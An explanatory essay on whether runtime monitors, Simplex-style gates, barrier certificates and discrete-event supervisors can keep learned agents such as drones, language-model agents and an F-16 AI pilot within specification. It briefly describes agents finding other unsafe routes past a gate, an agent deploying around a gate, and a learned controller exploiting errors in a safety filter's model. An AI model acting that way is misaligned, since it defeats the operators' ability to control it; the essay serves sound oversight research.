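# Whether layered runtime monitors can verify that a learned AI agent stays within its specification

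## What a runtime monitor can and cannot establish

Runtime verification checks a system against a written requirement while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads events as they occur and judges whether they comply. Theorem proving and model checking aim to show, before deployment, that every possible run of a system is correct. Such a proof usually concerns a model of the system, though, and Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* points out that the real implementation may behave slightly differently from its model. A monitor observes the implementation itself but covers fewer runs. Model checking considers all runs, while runtime verification considers one finite run that keeps growing (Leucker 2023).

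Learned agents are software whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural flight controller or a language model that operates tools. Runtime monitoring looks attractive for them because nobody has a complete model of what they will do. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes treating a language model as an opaque box whose reasoning cannot be verified, but whose observable behaviour monitors can still check against safety constraints.

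### The parts, on one drone

A delivery drone flown by a neural network, the agent, illustrates the terms used here. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours the operator allows, for example "after reaching cruising height, never descend below 100 metres". The trace is the sequence of states or events recorded during one run. For the drone, it contains height, speed, battery charge and command, logged once a second. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and outputs a verdict. A monitor that can also block or change a command before it reaches the motors is a gate. A supervisor is a layer that restricts or checks a faster layer below it, such as a route planner that decides every few minutes which zones the flight controller may enter. The fallback is the behaviour that takes over when the gate blocks the agent's command. This drone's fallback is to brake and hover.

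A monitor can check an agent only against the specification as written. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has found every way the program can send a message, and some of those may be deep in the code. The drone's rule has the same weakness. If "100 metres" means height above sea level, a drone can obey the rule and still fly into a hill. When a specification is translated from plain English, the result can differ widely from what was meant. In a benchmark reported in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

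### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Specifications usually describe runs without an end, while a monitor has only a finite beginning to go on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave monitors three possible verdicts on the trace so far:

- true, if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the specification;
- false, if every infinite continuation violates it;
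- inconclusive, in all other cases.

"True" and "false" are final, since nothing the drone does afterwards can overturn them. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) argues that "inconclusive" is better read as the absence of an answer than as a third kind of answer. Its theorems on the subject have computer-checked proofs.

For the requirement "never descend below 100 metres", the verdict is false if the trace contains a reading of 99 metres, because every continuation contains that reading too. If the drone has instead cruised at 150 metres for ten hours, the verdict is inconclusive, because some continuations go below 100 metres and others never do. It would still be inconclusive after ten years. This requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen and any violation shows up in a finite trace. A monitor can therefore detect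 a violation, but it can never confirm that the drone will always comply.

"Eventually land" behaves the other way round. At touchdown the verdict becomes true for good. Before touchdown, no amount of circling refutes the requirement, because the drone might still come down. Amjad and colleagues use the name guarantee property for a requirement that, whenever it holds, some finite trace confirms. (The two rules belong to different missions. Landing means going below 100 metres, so a monitor for both at once could output "false" before take-off.)

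A monitor can never reach a verdict on "return to base again and again", taken to mean infinitely often, because every finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it. A drone may leave for good after a thousand returns, or resume its rounds after a year's absence. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives almost the same case, a drone that must reach its destination and leave it infinitely often, as its example of a property that runtime verification cannot check. Amjad and colleagues show that "every request is eventually acknowledged", a standard requirement for servers, never receives a final verdict either.

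"Eventually land" and "return again and again" are both liveness properties, meaning any finite trace can still continue in a way that satisfies them. A theorem from the 1980s, which Amjad and colleagues prove again, states that every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. If a drone must return again and again without going below 100 metres, a monitor can detect only violations of the altitude requirement.

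Definitions of "monitorable" differ. The weakest requires only that at least one possible run receives a final verdict. "Leave by the northern corridor, or else return to base again and again" qualifies because a northern departure satisfies it at once, even though a drone that leaves by the south will never get a verdict. Bauer and colleagues require that a final verdict remain possible from every point of every run. All safety and guarantee properties meet that standard, but the verdict may never come, as the ten-hour flight at 150 metres shows. The strictest definition requires a verdict on every run after finitely many steps. Only requirements that are both safety and guarantee properties satisfy it, such as "Land within 1,800 one-second steps". Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement is therefore a way to ensure a verdict, but someone has to choose the number and defend it.

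A monitor can also give the provisional verdicts that Bauer and colleagues proposed, "presumably true" and "presumably false", and revise them as the trace grows. For "return again and again", the verdict is "presumably true" while the drone is at base and "presumably false" while it is out. The verdict changes with each trip and carries no guarantee.

### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is different from preventing it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) defines a property as monitorable if a monitor can reach a definitive verdict on it, and as enforceable if a mechanism can impose compliance.

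Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to halt the system just before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Only these properties fit the three limits on such a monitor. First, it observes a single run, so whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. This excludes a ban on information leaks, since whether one value reveals another depends on what the values would have been in other runs. Second, it cannot observe the future, so it cannot allow a violation that later steps might repair, since the run might stop before then. Third, it must reject a violating run after a finite number of steps.

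Some safety properties are not enforceable. One example is the rule that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A finite trace reveals any violation, but halting the system does not prevent one, because the clock keeps running. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general test. It divides events into those that the gate can block and those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. Roughly, a safety property is enforceable if every violation happens at an event that the gate can block. The gate can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It cannot enforce "Deliver within three time units of each request"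 because the violation happens at a clock tick. Adding a deadline to a requirement therefore helps a monitor detect violations, but does not help a gate that can only block events prevent them.

A gate cannot keep the drone above 100 metres just by blocking commands, because gravity still acts on the drone. If the control software halts at 150 metres, the drone can fall past 100 metres in a little over three seconds. For a physical system, then, a gate has to act before the violation and do more than halt the software.

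Basin and colleagues also require any gate to be sound, meaning that it stops every run that breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs alone. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that refuses everything is sound. Even selective refusal can leave few tasks completed properly. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service agents in which blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Completing the task is an "eventually" requirement, which a gate cannot enforce by refusing actions.

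### The Simplex pattern

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides the missing fallback. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. A monitor then checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

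Flight is harder, because nobody can look at a single motor command and tell whether it is "correct". Sha's rule asks for less. If a command might lead to instability, the system rejects it, and otherwise gives it the benefit of the doubt. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set this out as an algorithm, which for the drone runs as follows:

1. The agent reads the current state and proposes a command.
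2. The gate uses a model of the drone's motion to compute the state to which that command would lead.
3. The gate checks whether the fallback, starting from that next state, could still keep the drone above 100 metres from then on.
4. If so, the agent's command goes to the motors. If not, the fallback's command goes instead.

The third step matters most. A drone at 105 metres satisfies the specification at that moment, but if it is descending at 10 metres per second, the fallback may be unable to keep it within the specification. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states in which the requirement holds now, from the safe set, the states from which the fallback can ensure it continues to hold indefinitely.

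For example, if a drone is descending at 8 metres per second and the fallback slows it by 2 metres per second every second, the drone needs 16 metres to stop. At 130 metres, the agent proposes to keep descending at the same speed for one more second. That would put the drone at 122 metres, 22 metres above the 100-metre floor, so the gate allows it. A second later, the agent proposes the same action, which would take the drone to 114 metres and leave only 14 metres to stop. The gate blocks it, and the fallback brakes from 122 metres and levels the drone out at 106. If the gate had waited until the altimeter read 101 metres, the drone would have descended to 85 metres before stopping.

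The guarantee follows by induction. The drone starts in the safe set, every command that the gate accepts keeps it there, and so does the fallback from any safe state. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which can be a neural network, a human or a random number generator, so nobody has to redo it after retraining. This is the pattern's main attraction for learned agents.

The argument depends on a sound motion model, correct sensor readings and a fallback that works. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it functions correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs significantly from that model. Designers can allow for wind or a heavy parcel by requiring safety under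 every disturbance within set limits, but this shrinks the safe set and makes the gate intervene earlier.

For the third step, engineers can either compute the safe set in advance or have the gate simulate the fallback during the flight until it reaches a state known to be harmless, such as a stationary hover. Simulation handles complicated systems better, but its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. It can also work even if the fallback itself is not trustworthy. If a neural network proposes escape routes and the gate checks each one, the gate can keep the latest route that passed and follow it whenever no new one passes.

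Language-model agents usually lack the equation of motion that step two requires. For example, no equation predicts the state of a company's affairs after an agent sends an email. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judge runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents, but they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Barrier certificates

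A barrier certificate can show that a drone never leaves its safe set by checking a condition on the edge of the set instead of following every possible flight. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or more at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *h* equals zero, the system's motion must not lower it. If the motion is suitably smooth, *h* never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

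For the drone, let *d* be its height above the 100-metre floor, *v* its speed of descent and *a* the strongest braking available. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, so a suitable function while the drone descends is

*h* = 2*ad* − *v*².

The value of *h* is positive when the drone has more than enough room to stop and zero when it has exactly enough. If the drone brakes with strength *u*, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*a* − *u*). Full braking makes this rate zero, so a drone at *h* = 0 can keep *h* at zero and will stop just at the floor.

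A gate can use the same function to correct commands instead of switching the agent off. It requires that *h* never fall faster than some rate α(*h*), where α is zero at the edge and grows with distance from it. The drone's rule becomes 2*v*(*a* − *u*) ≤ α(*h*), which permits nearly any command high above the floor and only full braking at the edge. In between, the gate sends the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed.

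Wind gusts and other random influences require a different version, which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of ruling it out. Suppose a function is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average as the drone moves. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the function's starting value. If the function starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1 per cent.

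Checking a barrier certificate is usually easier than finding one. Hobbs and colleagues report that software can search for certificates automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials, though the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation. They also report that methods for computing safe sets in advance generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables. The sets these methods do find may be much smaller than necessary.

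### Four meanings of "certify"

In engineering, certifying a system means determining that it conforms to a set of standards. Research on monitors uses "certify" for at least four other claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

Verification can mean a proof about all runs, for example, that a given drone behind a given gate never goes below 100 metres. The Simplex argument and the barrier certificate both provide such a proof if the motion model is right.

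Verification can mean checking the run so far. With a trustworthy trace, a monitor can establish that a drone committed no violation up to 14:32 without needing a model of the drone, but this doesn't show that the drone will stay within its specification after that.

A bound on the probability of violation, such as "at most one flight in 10,000 breaks the floor", is a claim about many flights and holds for the assumed mix of weather, routes and parcels. Testing alone cannot establish very small bounds. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation reserves the term "extremely improbable" for failure rates of about one in a billion flight hours. A tester who sees no failure in *n* independent hours can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n* per hour. Establishing a rate of one in a billion this way would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than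 340 years with a thousand drones flying continuously.

The fourth claim is about the monitor rather than the drone. It is a bound on the false-alarm rate, for instance that the monitor raises an alarm on at most 1 per cent of compliant flights. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet this bound, because the bound does not limit misses, the violations that the monitor fails to report. Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that for lift doors, failing to detect a person in the way is the serious error, while a false alarm is easier to accept because there are usually stairs. A headline figure such as "95 per cent guaranteed" could refer to violations or to false alarms, so it is worth checking which.

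### Three ways to stack monitors

"Layered" monitoring also covers several arrangements. One is a stack of supervisors that work at different speeds. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a design for unmanned aircraft. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks the commands for following waypoints, another checks that the waypoints along the path are safe, and the slowest checks the allocation of tasks. Each layer has its own monitor and fallback. An upper layer relies on the layers below to carry out its commands, so a proof about waypoints is of little use if the aircraft cannot hold its course. Where engineers have a finite model of the machine, they can derive an upper layer automatically using formal supervisory control, a branch of control theory.

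Several monitors can also watch the same agent, in sequence or in parallel. Ferrando sketches such an arrangement for language models, with a filter for forbidden words or patterns, a check against rules of the domain, and a forecast of unsafe continuations. Monitors that can only halt the system are simple to combine, since Schneider shows that running them in tandem enforces all their policies. Fallbacks are harder to combine. Suppose the drone is about to hit the ground and also about to cross into forbidden airspace, and one monitor's fallback is to climb while the other's is to turn. A design that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground but cross the boundary, whereas a joint fallback could avoid both but is harder to build. If any of three monitors can stop a flight and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the rate for the group can reach 3 per cent. The chance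 that all three miss the same violation is the product of their separate miss rates only if their errors are independent, and monitors that learned from the same data may well miss the same violations.

The last arrangement is a monitor that checks another monitor. Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that look for dead or stale sensor signals and keep the gate from acting on them. Simple versions wait for a regular "heartbeat" from each component or test whether a reading lies within a reasonable range. They catch a monitor that has stopped working or is receiving absurd inputs, but they miss a verdict that is plausible and wrong. Catching that requires separate evidence about the drone, such as a radar altimeter reading to compare with the barometer's. The checking monitor can fail too, and adding another above it leaves the top one unchecked. The chain has to end in a component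 that people trust without another monitor, because it is small enough to prove correct and, as Schneider requires of any enforcement mechanism, the agent cannot interfere with it.

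## Two-level supervisors for machines with a known model

Engineers can derive a supervisor from a finite model of a machine and a specification, and the same calculation shows whether any supervisor could enforce that specification. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) sets out the theory of supervisory control behind this method. These supervisors have no learned components, so they show what layers can guarantee under the best conditions.

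### Events that a supervisor can and cannot prevent

The theory describes a machine by its states and by the events that move it from one state to another. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) starts with an office printer that is idle, working or broken. A print job takes it from idle to working, and a paper jam takes it from working to broken. The basic theory models the order of events but not the time between them.

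The start of a print job is a controllable event because a supervisor can prevent it, while a paper jam is uncontrollable. After every event, the supervisor decides which controllable events may come next, but it cannot make an event happen. Basin and colleagues' test for enforceable policies depends on the same distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events.

In an example production line, Machine 1 makes parts and drops each one into a buffer that holds only one part. As soon as Machine 2 is free, it automatically takes the part out, finishes it and ships it. The supervisor can prevent Machine 1 from starting, but once Machine 1 is running, nothing can stop it from finishing and dropping its part. The specification is that no part ever lands in a full buffer.

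Write *L* for all the event sequences that the line can physically produce, *K* for those that the specification allows, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. *K̄* contains the sequences in *K* together with all their beginnings. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if

*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

In words: if the line has obeyed the specification so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the line must still be obeying the specification after that event. They prove that a supervisor can bring about exactly the behaviour in *K* if and only if *K* is controllable. (*K* must also be non-empty and contain all its own beginnings.)

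The buffer rule fails this condition. If Machine 1 starts while the buffer is full, the rule is not yet broken, but Machine 1 may finish next and the supervisor cannot prevent it. When a specification fails the condition, there is always a largest controllable part of *K*, because the union of any two controllable sets of sequences is also controllable. For the production line, this part is given by the rule that Machine 1 may start only while the buffer is empty. This rule also excludes runs in which Machine 2 would have emptied the buffer in time, because the supervisor cannot force Machine 2 to do so. The drone's gate braked early for much the same reason. Sometimes the largest controllable part is empty, and then no supervisor can enforce the specification.

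The time needed to compute the largest controllable part is polynomial in the number of states, but each added component multiplies that number. Ten machines that can each be idle, working or broken have 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

### A slower supervisor on top

A hierarchy can keep these numbers down by having an upper supervisor work from a summary of what happens below. Zhong and Wonham proposed a two-level scheme of this kind in 1990, and *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad, 2008) describes how it works. Many lower-level events are silent, meaning they send nothing upward. When the lower level reaches certain states, an information map sends the upper level a summary event. The upper supervisor has a smaller model that consists only of these summary events. It makes a new decision only when one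 arrives, so it acts more slowly than the level below. If it forbids a summary event, the lower level has to enforce this by disabling its own controllable events.

The two levels are hierarchically consistent if the behaviour that results when the lower level carries out the upper supervisor's commands is exactly what the upper supervisor computed from its own model. The lower level must prevent everything the upper level forbids while keeping everything it permits possible. The production line shows that neither condition holds automatically.

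### A summary event that comes too late

Suppose the lower level already enforces the buffer rule and sends three summary events upward: "stored" when a part lands in the buffer, "shipped" when Machine 2 finishes a part, and "cleaned" when a worker has cleaned the buffer. The worker cleans the buffer after every shipment, and no part may land there until the cleaning is done.

The designer of the upper level marks "stored" as controllable, on the grounds that the lower level can always refuse to start Machine 1. The upper supervisor therefore lets the line run and forbids "stored" only between "shipped" and "cleaned". Then the following happens:

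1. Machine 1 starts. The upper level receives no report.
2. Machine 1 finishes, and the lower level reports "stored".
3. Machine 2 takes the part, again without a report.
4. Machine 1 starts on the next part, which the buffer rule permits because the buffer is empty. The upper level receives no report.
5. Machine 2 finishes, and the lower level reports "shipped". The upper supervisor now forbids "stored".
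6. Machine 1 finishes and drops its part into the buffer while the worker is cleaning it.

The lower level could not carry out the order. It could have prevented "stored" before step 2 by not starting Machine 1. By step 5 Machine 1 was already running, and the only event still needed to violate the order was uncontrollable.

A condition called output control consistency excludes this fault. For each state that triggers a report, it requires that the low-level events since the previous report either always include a controllable event or never do. "Stored" violates this condition because Machine 1's start sometimes comes after the previous report and sometimes before it.

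The problem can be fixed by having the lower level also send "begun" whenever Machine 1 starts. "Begun" is then always controllable, while "stored" never is. The upper supervisor's model now includes the dangerous sequence, in which Machine 1 begins a part while Machine 2 is working, Machine 2 ships first, and the new part arrives during cleaning. The largest controllable plan lets Machine 1 begin only at the start and after each "cleaned". The lower level can carry out this plan, but the two machines never run at the same time, which reduces output. The upper model is still a summary, since it leaves out the moment when Machine 2 takes a part.

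A summary can satisfy output control consistency and still mislead. Take Machine 1 alone, with its start unreported again, and suppose that each job ends in either "stored" or "broken". Both summary events are controllable, because the lower level can prevent them by refusing the start. The upper supervisor can therefore permit "stored" and forbid "broken", and in the upper-level model the machine then produces parts without breaking down. But the lower level can prevent breakdowns only by never starting the machine, so it produces no parts. Zhong and Wonham call two summary events partners if the lower level can't block one without blocking the other. They proved that a system with output control consistency and no partners is hierarchically consistent. Reporting the start solves this case too, because both outcomes become uncontrollable and the upper supervisor can decide only whether the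 machine should start.

The line can also get stuck. Suppose Machine 1 silently loads either steel or brass, and the upper supervisor decides afterwards which kind of part the machine may release. If the machine has loaded steel and the supervisor then permits only brass, the job can never end, although the upper model contains a way to finish it. The observer property, which goes back to *Hierarchical control of discrete-event systems* (Wong and Wonham, 1996), rules this out. It requires that whenever the upper model contains a way to complete the task, the lower level can complete it in that way, whatever it has silently done so far.

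### When some events are invisible

So far, each supervisor has received every event at its own level. If sensors miss some events, a supervisor has to make the same decision after any two histories that produce the same observations. A specification is observable if it never requires different decisions after such histories. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the standard result that a supervisor that achieves the specification exists exactly when the specification is controllable and observable.

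The two supervisors may differ in what they can observe. Suppose the upper model distinguishes good parts from faulty ones, but the upper supervisor receives no signal to distinguish them. At the lower level, a scale clicks before every faulty part, but the click is not a summary event. A rule that stops Machine 1 after a faulty part then appears impossible to enforce in the upper model, although the lower level could easily enforce it.

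Observation consistency rules out such mismatches. It requires that any two sequences that look the same at the upper level have counterparts that look the same at the lower level (Komenda and Masopust, 2022, *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*). "Good part" and "faulty part" fail this requirement because only the faulty part comes with a click. A companion condition, local observation consistency, applies when two low-level histories look the same and the upper model allows the same controllable event after both. The lower level must then be able to reach that event after either history, through intermediate steps that also look the same.

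Engineers have to check these conditions before relying on them. Masopust (2026), in *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems*, proves that checking local observation consistency takes polynomial time if the model is deterministic, meaning that an event leads from a given state to at most one next state. For nondeterministic models the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

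Deterministic models are easier to check because the checking program has fewer cases to compare. For a deterministic model with 20 states, it compares 400 pairs of states. For a nondeterministic model of the same size, it may have to compare about a trillion pairs of sets of states. The proof corrects an earlier claim that deterministic models are no easier. Masopust also offers a quick test for nondeterministic models. If a model passes, the condition holds, but a model that fails may still satisfy it.

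Observation consistency is harder to check. Komenda and Masopust show that checking it is PSPACE-hard even for deterministic models, and they leave open whether any algorithm can decide it in every case. They suggest choosing the summary so that the condition holds automatically, which it does if every event the sensors detect is a summary event, or if the sensors detect every summary event. Including the scale's click in the summary would meet the first of these conditions.

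### Nine supervisors for an MRI table

Supervisors can also work side by side, each supervising its own part of the machine. But Ramadge and Wonham point out that two supervisors that each let the machine finish its tasks may block it when they act together. Komenda and Masopust (2023), in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, use conditions from the two-level theory to show when a group of local supervisors permits exactly the same behaviour as the best single supervisor for the whole machine.

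This method was tested on the patient table of an MRI scanner. The model has four sets of requirements and four components, which have 15, 128, 1 and 2 states, or 3,840 joint states. The calculations ran on a laptop with 15 gigabytes of memory.

| Design | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine local supervisors | 3,334 | 26,763 | 5.42 seconds |
| One supervisor for the whole table | 68,672 | 616,000 | 4,006 seconds |
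| Four upper-level supervisors, from the 2022 work | 3,768 | 31,486 | about 11 seconds |

The nine local supervisors have about a twentieth as many states as the single supervisor, and the laptop computed them more than 700 times faster. A further calculation confirmed that together they behave exactly like the single supervisor. When Komenda and Masopust tried to compute one supervisor across all four components for just one of the four sets of requirements, the laptop ran out of memory after 65 minutes.

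The original model assumed that supervisors observe every event, so to test partial observation, Komenda and Masopust chose which events to hide. They hid none of the events that coordinate the components, because they had no algorithm for checking the consistency condition that their theorem requires. The result therefore applies to machines whose sensors detect the events through which components interact.

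### Why a learned agent does not fit

All these guarantees assume a finite and exact model of the lower level. Safety still holds if the model includes sequences that the machine never produces, though the supervisor is then stricter than necessary. The proof does not cover sequences that the machine can produce but the model omits. For task completion and hierarchical consistency, extra sequences are also harmful, because the upper supervisor may rely on a continuation that does not exist.

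A learned agent does not come with such a model. Cai lists ChatGPT prompting among the systems that event models can describe, and an engineer can log prompts and tool calls as events. But a language model's next action depends on all the text in its context, and nobody can list the action sequences it will never produce. Retraining may also change them. The same visible event can leave the agent in different internal states, so a finite model of it would probably be nondeterministic, which is the hard case in Masopust's theorem. Some researchers work from data instead, as in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026). Engineers can also estimate a model while the agent runs, but hidden states that the recorded runs never revealed may invalidate the guarantee.

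Another response is to keep several candidate models and look for a supervisor that works for all of them. Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad found that checking each candidate separately is not enough. Suppose that Machine 1 always finishes its part in one model and always breaks down in the other. Each model on its own satisfies Zhong and Wonham's strict condition, because it has only one outcome. Taken together, the models again contain the partners "stored" and "broken", so the condition fails.

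*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) models only the workflow around the agent and assumes that the language model may propose any action at any time. A gate between the language model and its tools tracks approvals and budgets. Each human approval adds one to the approval count and each deployment subtracts one, so the agent cannot deploy twice on a single approval, however it words the request. Gu and Zhu treat tool-call results, human decisions and outside incidents as uncontrollable events, and derive the supervisor using the Ramadge–Wonham calculation.

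In their example, an agent releases new software, and an incident may freeze all releases at any moment. If nothing can stop a rollout once it has started, the software may go live during a freeze, just as Machine 1 dropped its part during cleaning. The calculation showed that safe deployment requires a later step that the supervisor can still block, which a two-phase rollout provides.

Gu and Zhu prove that safety in the model carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and they describe what goes wrong without each:

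- The model must match the system at the start. It must not contain an approval that no human gave.
- Each step must match its counterpart in the model. A call that deletes the production database must not count as one that deletes the staging copy.
- The model must treat every unsafe situation as forbidden. If it omits leaked credentials, the supervisor will not prevent a leak.
- Nothing may bypass the gate. The guarantee fails if the agent deploys directly from a command line, or if nobody tells the gate that an incident has frozen releases.

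Even then, the proof covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often, not their content. A patch that has passed its tests and received human approval may therefore still contain a backdoor.

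## A safety filter on an F-16

An aircraft obeys the same equations of motion whether a human or a neural network flies it. Its supervisor can therefore use a model of the aircraft and doesn't need a model of the agent. Nobody has such a model for a learned agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of this kind, called Guardrails, and its flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Guardrails contains no learned components.

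F-16s already had an automatic safety system that takes over completely when it predicts a crash. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A complete takeover suits an unconscious pilot, but Guardrails takes over gradually so that a conscious pilot can fly along the edge of what is allowed.

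### Simulating the way out

Guardrails represents an operating limit as a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is zero or more while the aircraft stays within the limit. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, *h* is the altitude minus 18,700. For a geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross, *h* is based on the distance to the line, converted into a time to collision. When several limits apply, *h* is the smallest of their values.

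Like the drone's gate, Guardrails relies on a fallback. On the VISTA, this backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails also needs a backup safe set, a small set of states from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the jet within its limits indefinitely. Here, those are the states in which the jet has completed the turn. Guardrails tests only the jet's current state, by simulating the backup turn from there. It never defines the full set of states from which the jet could still escape, which is much harder to write down.

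Let *x* be the current state, *x*(θ) the state that the simulation predicts after θ seconds of the backup turn, and *T* the length of the simulation. Let *b* be a function that is zero or more inside the backup safe set. Guardrails computes

*s*(*x*) = min { *b*(*x*(*T*)), min *h*(*x*(θ)) over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T* }.

The first term checks that the turn ends in the backup safe set. The second term is the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. The states with *s* ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set.

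Suppose a jet flies straight at a geofence at 200 metres per second and its backup turn is banked at 60 degrees. The turn has a radius of about 2.35 kilometres, so the jet gets that much closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it. If *h* is the distance to the fence in kilometres, the jet rolls into the turn instantly, and the first term is not the smaller one, then *s* is the current distance minus 2.35. At 5 kilometres, *s* is 2.65. At 2 kilometres, *s* is negative, so this turn can no longer keep the jet from crossing the fence, even though it has not crossed yet.

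Guardrails then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The blending parameter λ is 0 when the pilot has full control and 1 when the backup does. Guardrails sets it to e^(−β*s*) while *s* is positive and to 1 otherwise, where β is a constant the engineers choose. With β at 1 per kilometre, the jet in the example gets 7 per cent of its command from the backup at 5 kilometres from the fence, 52 per cent at 3 kilometres and all of it at 2.35 kilometres.

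The proof concerns the edge of the implicit safe set, the only place where the pilot's command could take the jet out of the set. There λ equals 1, so the pilot's command has no weight and the jet follows the backup, which keeps it in the set from any state in the set. With a simulated backup, choosing the permitted command closest to the pilot's, as the drone's barrier gate did, would require working out how *s* responds to each state variable, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft. Guardrails uses only the value of *s*, but near a limit it also dilutes commands that would have been harmless.

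### The flights of September 2024

Guardrails flew at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024, on five flights with fourteen test points, or planned trials. It supervised a human pilot every time, although the VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot.

In the simplest trial, Guardrails had to keep the load factor, the g-force the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and commanded far more. Guardrails never passed on a command above the limit, but the force measured on board still exceeded it by fractions of a g.

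The altitude trial had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to dive through the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit. But while the pilot was pushing against the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down for nearly a minute as control shifted back and forth.

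To test the geofence, the pilot flew straight at it. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the fence, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds commanding aggressive rolls towards it. With λ close to 1, these had little effect. Later trials combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew at the fence, turned away, got control back, and then flew at the fence again with the nose down, so that the jet reached the altitude floor at the same time. Guardrails let the pilot pull up but capped the command at 4 g. In another trial, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot tried to break the limits several times. The jet stayed inside the fence and above the floor, but the load factor again slightly exceeded its limit.

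Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen test points as successes. For altitude and position that seems fair. But the aircraft violated the literal specification "never exceed 4 g", and a monitor checking the measured trace would have output "false". Guardrails enforced the load limit by capping the command, which is enough if the aircraft responds as the model predicts, with a simple lag and no overshoot. The real aircraft's response was more complicated, which caused the overshoots. A lower cap or a better model of the response could remove them.

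### Is a hostile pilot like a learned agent?

In theory, replacing the pilot with an AI is harmless. The theorem covers either one if its commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state, except for jumps at particular moments. A neural network that issues commands at regular intervals and holds each one until the next can meet this condition.

A flight test mostly checks the theorem's assumptions, above all the aircraft model, and only in the states that the pilot visits. The steepest bank that Singletary and colleagues describe is 75 degrees, and their backup turn assumes a bank below 90. An agent trained for dogfights might well roll upside down, which would violate that assumption. A learned controller can also reverse its commands faster than a human pilot can. If its training rewarded breaking the limits, it could try millions of simulated attacks and keep the ones that exploit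 an error in the aircraft model. The test pilots made fourteen attempts, all successful. Even if those attempts were a random sample, which they were not, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in five.

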